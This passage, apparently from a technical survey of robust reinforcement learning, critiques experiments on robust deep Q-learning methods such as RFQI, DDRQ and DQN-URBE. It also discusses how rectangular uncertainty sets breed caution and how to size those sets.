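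RFQI's uncertainty set excludes every Cart-Pole model with a longer pole or a weaker push. Cart-Pole's physics contain no randomness, so even a small change moves all the probability from one next state to another, and the total-variation distance between the original and changed models is 1.

When an action has only one possible next state and the fail state is worth 0, the total-variation target is the ordinary target with discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$. Hopper's physics are deterministic, so RFQI with $\gamma = 0.99$ and radius $\rho = 0.5$ should learn almost the same Q-function there as FQI with a discount factor of 0.495. A reward ten steps ahead then has a weight of 0.0009 instead of 0.90.

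An agent this short-sighted could hardly learn to hop from scratch, so much of RFQI's skill probably comes from staying close to the actions in the file. A small discount factor can help here because errors in the value estimates accumulate over fewer steps. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.495 reduces the bound on the Q-error from 100 times the error of one update to about twice that error.

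The FQI baseline used a discount factor of 0.99, so the most informative missing comparison for RFQI is FQI with a discount factor of 0.495 on the same data. If its curves matched RFQI's, the dual network would be unnecessary on these tasks. The chosen radius for Half-Cheetah was 0.3, which makes the matching discount factor about 0.69. Half-Cheetah also has no fail state, since its episodes continue after the robot falls.

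DDRQ's results on Cart-Pole are harder to explain. A chi-square set around a deterministic model contains only that model, so a perfect implementation of DDRQ would be the same as ordinary DQN. Yet the two agents performed very differently.

Errors in the dual network could explain the improvement. If the program applies the root to each transition, errors in either direction lower the target. For a next state worth 50, the formula returns 49.5 when the network predicts a dual variable of 52, and 48 when it predicts 48. These errors are likely to be largest where the value changes quickly between states, for example when the pole is about to fall, so they might teach the agent to avoid such states. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, the improvement is a side effect of approximation rather than protection by the uncertainty set.

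### A windy grid

Cliffwalking is a better test of the chi-square target because its transitions are random. A robot crosses a small grid beside water, and with probability $p$ the wind moves it in a random direction. The robot earns 5 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for entering the water. Liang and colleagues trained DRQ, the tabular version of their method, for 3 million steps at $p=0.5$. They then tested it at values of $p$ up to 0.9, with 100 episodes per setting and 100 random seeds.

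The robust policies moved away from the water before heading for the goal, which makes sense as a response to stronger wind. They took longer but fell in less often. A radius of 1.0 gave the best returns for $p$ between 0.6 and 0.8, and a radius of 1.5 was best at $p = 0.9$.

The robust policies also beat ordinary Q-learning at the training value of 0.5. No policy can have a higher discounted return in the nominal model than the optimal one, so either ordinary Q-learning had not converged or the test used undiscounted returns. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in training, arriving five steps later reduces the value of the goal from 5 to 2.95, so an ordinary agent has good reason to risk the water. If the test does not discount for the delay, that risk is no longer worth taking. An ordinary agent trained with a discount factor closer to 1 might then take the safer route without any uncertainty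 set.

The same reasoning may explain why R-contamination did about as well as ordinary Q-learning in most tests and worse in some. Contamination acts largely like a smaller discount factor, and an agent that gives less weight to future rewards may take more risks to arrive early. Liang and colleagues instead attribute the results to R-contamination being too conservative.

### Tables trained on a noisy simulator

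Roy and colleagues reversed the usual test by training the agent in an altered simulator and testing it on the unaltered task. During training, the simulator moved the agent to a random state with probability $p$ after each action, with $p$ ranging from 0.001 to 0.3. They used tables instead of deep networks, on tasks that included Cart-Pole, an inverted pendulum, a taxi game and a walk across a frozen lake.

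The best robust agents generally collected more reward than ordinary Q-learning, but the results again appear only as curves. A reviewer of the paper by Roy and colleagues observed that the advantage first grew and then shrank as $p$ increased. According to the paper, such a decline should occur when the proxy region extends too far beyond valid probabilities. Another reviewer complained that the main text contained only one experiment, with hardly any discussion. The experiments covered three learning methods, but the figures show only Q-learning.

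The scores also varied erratically with the size of the region, which Roy and colleagues attributed to their small sample. They chose the size by cross-validation and plotted the best robust agent against the ordinary one. If ten equally good agents differed only by chance, the best would score about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, so this comparison can show an advantage that is only noise. In theory, using the same region for every state and action should leave the policy unchanged in a task that never ends, which is another reason to doubt the advantage.

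### Worst-case training against randomised training

Mankowitz and colleagues included the missing baseline in their 2019 experiments, though they used an actor-critic method instead of deep Q-learning. Their robust agent's target used the lowest value across three simulators. They trained each agent five times for 30,000 episodes, on nine tasks, and tested it on three settings not used in training.

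The robust agent did better than the ordinary one on all nine tasks. The soft-robust agent beat the ordinary agent on eight but did not beat the robust one. Since the robust and soft-robust agents used the same three simulators, this is evidence that taking the minimum itself can help. On Cart-Pole and a pendulum task, both agents also did about as well as the ordinary one in the nominal environment.

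Mankowitz and colleagues used the same two tasks to check other explanations. They trained the ordinary agent for three times as many episodes, to make up for the extra next states in the robust target. This did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse, which they attribute to overfitting to the nominal environment. An ordinary agent trained with domain randomisation over the same three simulators also did significantly worse than the robust and soft-robust agents.

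The tests may favour taking the minimum. In the main experiments, the nominal setting was the smallest of the three, and the test settings were usually further out in the same direction. If the largest setting is also the hardest, the minimum usually selects the simulator closest to the test, while randomised training weights all three equally. Mankowitz and colleagues examined this by also using the middle or largest setting as the nominal one. The ordinary agent improved as its training setting came closer to the test settings, but the robust agent still did at least as well, so closeness to the test does not fully explain the robust agent's success.

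Their domain randomisation was narrow, however, because it used only three models. Designers often draw parameters from a continuous range, and a wide enough range would have included the test settings. The result shows that worst-case training can beat averaging over the same three models on two small tasks, but not how it compares with randomised training over a broad range.

On Cart-Pole with discrete actions, by contrast, soft-robust DQN roughly matched both DDRQ and RFQI, although it trains on several models without taking a minimum. These comparisons involve different targets and data, so they are inconclusive, but they give no sign that a deep Q-learning agent needs to train against the worst case once it has several simulators to learn from. On Hopper, however, soft-robust training performed so poorly that Panaganti and colleagues left it out of most of their graphs.

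### How far the older results still count

These experiments, from 2017 to 2024, all ran in simulation. The most dependable finding is that an ordinary deep Q-network trained at one setting can fail when the physics change. Three research groups found this on Cart-Pole with different networks and kinds of change.

The rankings of the robust methods are much less dependable, partly because the agents called "DQN" differed so much. RTD-DQN's Double DQN baseline had 562 weights and trained for at most 140,000 steps, while DDRQ's baselines come from an experiment that allowed up to 100 million steps on the same task. A network can fail under changed physics because it barely learned the task or because it adapted too closely to one version of the task, and a robust loss may not help equally with both problems.

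Cart-Pole is also a poor guide to larger problems. A simple rule can balance poles of very different lengths, and the tests usually change only one or two parameters at a time. A real robot may differ from its simulator in friction, motor delay and weight at once. None of these experiments tests a deep Q-network that uses camera images under changed physics, where fitting the dual variable could be much harder.

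The missing comparisons would take little compute on Cart-Pole. An experimenter could train the same network with ordinary, averaged and worst-case targets, and with randomised physics, using the same range of pole lengths and dozens of training runs for each. If randomised training did as well as the worst-case target, a designer with several simulators would have little reason to use a robust loss. A designer with only one simulator cannot randomise the physics, so the relevant comparison in that case is between the robust loss and ordinary Q-learning with a range of discount factors.

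## How large should the uncertainty set be?

A robust target is only as sensible as the set of models used to compute it, and the user has to choose that set. Theoretical work gives little help because it usually takes the set's size as given. Chen and colleagues, for example, leave the radius for the user to choose. A larger set protects against more models, but adding models can lower the targets and never raise them, and the agent gives up reward for this protection even if the added models never occur.

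### Small deductions add up

Suppose uncertainty lowers every target by the same amount $d$. The next-state values inside the targets then fall too, so the deductions add up over repeated updates, as update errors do, to a total of $d/(1-\gamma)$. A deduction of 0.1 per target therefore lowers the Q-values by 1 at $\gamma=0.9$ and by 10 at $\gamma=0.99$.

Equal deductions leave the policy unchanged in a task that never ends, but unequal ones can make inaction look best. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while it works and 0.5 per step while it idles. At $\gamma=0.99$, working is worth 100 if the robot never breaks down, and idling is worth 50. Suppose also that the uncertainty set allows only a working robot to break down for good, with probability up to $p$ per step. Working is then worth $1/(1-0.99(1-p))$ in the worst case. If $p$ exceeds 0.0101, or about one percentage point, this value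 falls below 50 and the robot stays idle.

### One pole, or a different pole at every step

Rectangularity also makes the learned policy more cautious, because it lets the adversary choose the worst pole length separately in each state, even though a real pole has only one length.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for balancing a pole through both phases of a manoeuvre. A short pole always survives phase one and survives phase two with probability 0.6. For a long pole, these probabilities are reversed. Without discounting, the manoeuvre has an expected reward of 6 with either pole. The rectangular set also contains a model in which the pole is long in phase one and short in phase two, which lowers the probability of success to 0.36 and the expected reward to 3.6. If the robot can instead stop beforehand for a guaranteed reward of 5, the robust policy stops, although the manoeuvre would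 earn more on average with either real pole.

The gap widens over longer tasks. If one pole length carries a 1 per cent risk of falling at each step in the first half of a 200-step task, and the other carries the same risk in the second half, a pole of either length survives with probability 0.37. The rectangular worst case applies the risk at all 200 steps, which lowers the probability to 0.13. Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to a chess player who prepares for the worst in every position separately, although some of the positions could never occur in the same game.

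Forbidding the adversary to change models over time does not help, because "long in phase one, short in phase two" is itself one fixed model in the rectangular set. Grand-Clément proves more generally that, for any set of models, if the adversary can choose among them after seeing each state and action, the worst case equals that of the smallest rectangular set containing them. An agent such as RTD-DQN, which takes the minimum over five pole lengths for every label, therefore guards against every combination of those lengths across states and actions. This is reasonable for gusts of wind or a shifting load, which can change from one step to the next, but too cautious for a fixed pole.

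### What we lose without rectangularity

Without rectangularity, a single recorded transition has no robust target of its own, so the robust TD loss is no longer available.

The computation also becomes much harder. As mentioned earlier, evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard, and *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) proves that this is true even for some convex sets with flat sides. With only two listed models, evaluation is easy because a program can compute the policy's value under each and take the lower one, but finding the best policy is still NP-hard in general. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves such a result for policies that depend only on the current state and the time, with or without randomisation.

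Policies are easier to evaluate over some structured sets. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness result does not apply to sets that limit the $L_p$ norm of the changes, and gives a method for evaluating policies over them. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) builds every transition distribution from a few shared factors, which also allows efficient policy evaluation. But Grand-Clément's 2026 notes show that the full problem remains intractable in general for these factored sets, and that the best policy may need memory even with a single factor.

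*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* proposes a practical alternative called IWOCS (incremental worst-case search). It trains an ordinary agent on one model, searches for the model on which the resulting policy does worst, trains another ordinary agent on that model, and repeats. In each state, it scores each action by its lowest Q-value across the trained agents and takes the action with the highest score. In the pole example, this gives the manoeuvre its correct value of 6.

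The method can be too optimistic because each Q-function assumes that the agent will follow the best policy for that model. In Grand-Clément's three-state example, where $p$ is either 0 or 1, each action's lowest Q-value across the two models is 3.84 at $\gamma=0.9$, but no stationary policy can guarantee more than 2.37. IWOCS relies on a rectangular uncertainty set to rule out such gaps, and the set in this example is not rectangular over state-action pairs.

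### Where the set can come from

An uncertainty set has a coverage guarantee if it contains the true environment with a known probability. Grand-Clément shows that, with at least that probability, the exact robust policy earns no less in the true environment than its worst-case value over the set.

| Source of the set | Coverage guarantee |
|---|---|
| Confidence region from real transitions | Yes, at the chosen confidence level |
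| Known physical range | Yes, if the range and the equations are right |
| Quantile of prediction errors | For a typical next outcome, not for the whole model |
| Held-out environments | None for the set, but they can test the policy |
| Expert scenarios | Only for the listed scenarios |

A confidence region needs data from the real environment, not from the simulator. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes and the designer has observed it 1,000 times. Hoeffding's inequality then puts the true probability within 0.043 of the observed share with 95 per cent confidence. Covering 10,000 state-action pairs at once with the same confidence widens the margin to 0.080 and takes 10 million observations, 1,000 for each pair. Intervals designed for rare events are tighter. After 1,000 steps without a breakdown, such an interval allows a breakdown probability of up to 0.012 at the same overall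 confidence, which would still keep the robot in the earlier example idle.

With continuous states, no state-action pair repeats, so this approach doesn't carry over directly. It is more practical to estimate a few physical parameters, such as friction, and build the set from their confidence intervals. The guarantee then also depends on the equations of motion being right. Taking the worst case separately at every step preserves the guarantee, since the rectangular set contains all the original models, but it makes the policy more cautious.

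Known physical ranges can also define the uncertainty set. If a manufacturer guarantees that a part weighs between 1 and 3 kilograms, a set containing every weight in that range includes the true weight without any statistics, though a short list of weights may miss the worst one. Specifying which parameters are uncertain also keeps the set small. For bandit problems, which are decisions without later states, *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) criticises balls around the training distribution as so large that they make policies overly conservative. It instead models uncertainty in particular conditional distributions.

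Another way to set the radius is to use prediction errors. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains the radius to match a high quantile of recent forecast errors, with separate penalties for radii that are too large and too small. The method is for one-step decisions, and longer tasks need a much higher quantile. If the error at each step independently has a 95 per cent chance of staying within the radius, the chance that it does so for all 200 steps of an episode is about 0.004 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take a quantile of about 99.97 per cent.

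*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sizes an ellipsoid to cover a chosen share of sampled Q-values. That share is measured only on the samples, so it is a poor guide to the real environment if the sampled Q-values are all wrong in the same way.

A designer can also train agents with several radii and keep the one that performs best in environments not used for training. This compares performance directly, but it doesn't show that the chosen set contains the real environment. The best agent's score is also biased upwards, because the agent was chosen for that score. Testing it again in new environments avoids the bias. If it succeeds in all of 59 new environments drawn at random from those where it will be used, the designer can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than about 5 per cent of all such environments. This conclusion doesn't depend on the uncertainty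 set, but it doesn't extend to real robots if the tests use altered simulators, because those aren't a random sample of real robots.

### DQN-URBE

Derman and colleagues attribute excess caution to both rectangularity and oversized uncertainty sets. To address this, they propose URBE (the uncertainty robust Bellman equation), a method for estimating how uncertain the robust Q-values are.

In the tabular version, the agent starts with a prior distribution over transition probabilities and updates it after each observation. The uncertainty set is a ball around the current average model. Its centre moves as data arrive, but Derman and colleagues keep its radius fixed because optimising the radius during learning would be too hard.

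DQN-URBE, the deep version, does not update the set at all. It uses a fixed list of models and the same robust target as RTD-DQN. A second output of the network estimates a variance $w(s,a)$ for each robust Q-value, which is large for states and actions unlike those the agent has already tried. The agent then takes the action with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a)+\beta\,\zeta_a\sqrt{w(s,a)},$$

where $\zeta_a$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ sets the strength of exploration. If waiting has a robust value of 5 with no uncertainty, and moving has a value of 4.5 with $\beta\sqrt w=1$, the agent moves 31 per cent of the time. An agent that only maximised $Q$ would always wait.

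Derman and colleagues tested URBE on three tasks. One is a seven-state problem in which a safe action earns 0.14 and risky actions earn 1 with a probability that changes during the run from 0.001 to 0.8, then 0.1, then 0.9. The robust policy always takes the safe action, so it earns 0.14 per episode. If the four periods were equally long, always taking the risk would average 0.45, and switching at exactly the right times would average 0.50. URBE adapted to the changes and did better than UBE, an earlier method with the same kind of exploration but no robust target.

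In the second task, a Mars rover had to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move towards the goal could end the episode in failure, with a probability of 0.005 in training. The robust agents used a list of 15 failure probabilities drawn between 0 and 1. Robust DQN never reached the goal, even at 0.005. DQN-URBE did well at 0.005, and its performance fell less than ordinary DQN's as the probability rose.

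Robust DQN stayed put because of the values in the list. If the 15 draws were uniform, the largest would average 0.94, so almost every attempt would fail under the worst-case model. If the largest value had been 0.02, a rover 15 moves from the goal could have reached it 74 per cent of the time in the worst case. The result is therefore stronger evidence against choosing the list carelessly than against worst-case training.

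On Cart-Pole the agents trained with a 0.75-metre pole, and the robust agents' list had 15 lengths drawn from a normal distribution around that value. DQN-URBE scored best at the training length and at longer ones, while robust DQN was too cautious at the training length. Derman and colleagues then changed the pole to 1.25 metres during training. DQN-URBE recovered its full score, but robust DQN did not. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* calls recovery through further learning "resilience" and reserves "robustness" for policies that cope without further learning. Resilience does not help a robot that can no longer learn once it is in use.

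DQN-URBE and robust DQN train on the same kind of robust target, so with perfect training they would learn the same Q-values. The difference in their results must come either from exploration, which may have led DQN-URBE to useful states that robust DQN never visited, or from random choices that continued during the test. The experiments do not separate these explanations. Derman and colleagues acknowledge that the deep version violates several assumptions of their theory, and report the rover and Cart-Pole scores mostly as curves.

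### Raising the radius during training

A large radius can also make learning difficult, because an agent that expects every action to fail gets little guidance. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small KL radius and raise it towards a target $\rho_{\max}$ during training.

In the KL formula, the dual variable $\beta$ is the rate at which the worst-case next-state value falls as the radius grows. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DQN-URBE.) Over a whole task, the deductions compound as before, so the value falls at a rate of $\gamma\bar\beta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar\beta$ is the average dual variable. In the example with next states worth 10, 6 and 0, $\beta$ was about 10 at a radius of 0.069. If every state were similar and $\gamma=0.9$, raising the radius by 0.001 would lower each target by 0.009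 directly and the final values by 0.09.

After each round of training, the method changes the radius to

$$\rho_{t+1}=\rho_t-\kappa\Big(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\beta-2\alpha\,(\rho_{\max}-\rho_t)\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ is a step size and $\alpha$ sets the pull towards the target. The radius grows while this pull outweighs the cost of more robustness.

The radius of the uncertainty set can stop short of its target by $\gamma\bar\beta/(2\alpha(1-\gamma))$, where $\bar\beta$ is the average dual variable. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha=1$, $\bar\beta=0.01$ and a target of 1, the radius stops at about 0.5. Doubling all the rewards would double the dual variable, and the radius would stop at about 0.01 even though the task is the same. Anyone using the method should therefore report the final radius as well as the target.

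Satheesh and colleagues tested the curriculum on four simulated robots with PPO, DDPG and SAC, three algorithms for continuous actions. They did not test it with DQN, but DDPG and SAC are the closest to it because they also train Q-networks. The table gives average returns for four of the twelve algorithm-robot pairs, with each physical parameter multiplied by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3.

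| Robot and algorithm | Ordinary | Fixed radius of 1 | Steadily rising radius | Random radius | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, PPO | 856 | 998 | 617 | 1,083 | 1,602 |
| Hopper, PPO | 562 | 394 | 585 | 383 | 654 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 512 | 601 | 702 | 920 | 832 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 2,219 | 1,997 | 1,741 | 2,916 | 3,318 |

Across all robots, algorithms and disturbances, including noisy actions and sensors, the curriculum was among the best two methods in 154 of 180 settings. Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1 per cent over the next-best method. Each method had only five training runs, and some results varied widely. For example, the 95 per cent margin for the curriculum on Hopper with DDPG was 455 points. Satheesh and colleagues call the random-radius agent "domain randomization", but it varies the radius, not the physics, so the paper still lacks a comparison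 with ordinary randomised training.

It is also unclear what the radius did in these experiments. The robots' simulated physics are deterministic, so with exact KL targets the fixed-radius agent would have matched the ordinary one, and the best dual variable would have been zero. The large differences must come from how the program approximates the targets. The curriculum may have improved training in general. If it mainly added robustness, its lead over ordinary training should grow with the mismatch, but on Half-Cheetah with PPO the lead fell from 871 points when the physics changed by up to 10 per cent to 550 when they changed by up to 50 per cent.

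### Worst case or average?

Soft-robust training depends on how often the designer expects each model to occur and on when the environment draws the model. A soft-robust target averages next-state values at every step, as if the environment drew a new model each time. Grand-Clément shows that only the average transition probabilities then matter, so the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. Deep Q-learning can solve it with the ordinary loss, in a simulator that redraws its parameters at every step.

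If a robot keeps the same pole throughout, redrawing the pole's length during an episode gives the wrong success rate. In the two-phase manoeuvre, redrawing the length before each phase gives a success probability of $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, while drawing it once gives 0.60. Redrawing can also underestimate success. If a short pole never falls and a long one falls with probability 0.1 at each of ten steps, redrawing gives a survival rate of 60 per cent, while drawing once gives 67 per cent. Domain randomisation with one draw per episode matches a robot with a fixed pole better, but Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy for it is intractable in general, even with two models.

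Averaging suits cases like the fleet of robots described earlier, where successes can offset failures. Training against the worst case is more suitable when there is only one expensive machine, when a failure would be irreversible, or when we don't know how often each model occurs. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* also makes the choice depend on how critical the application is.

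A middle course is to take the worst case over the proportions. Suppose the designer of that fleet knows only that the most dangerous pole length makes up between a third and 60 per cent of the fleet, with the rest evenly split. The lowest averaged target is then 6.9, compared with a robust target of 4.6. Grand-Clément shows that when the environment redraws the model at every step, this is also a robust Markov decision process, whose uncertainty set contains the possible average models. The same robust loss applies, with a smaller set that excludes the case where every robot has the worst pole.
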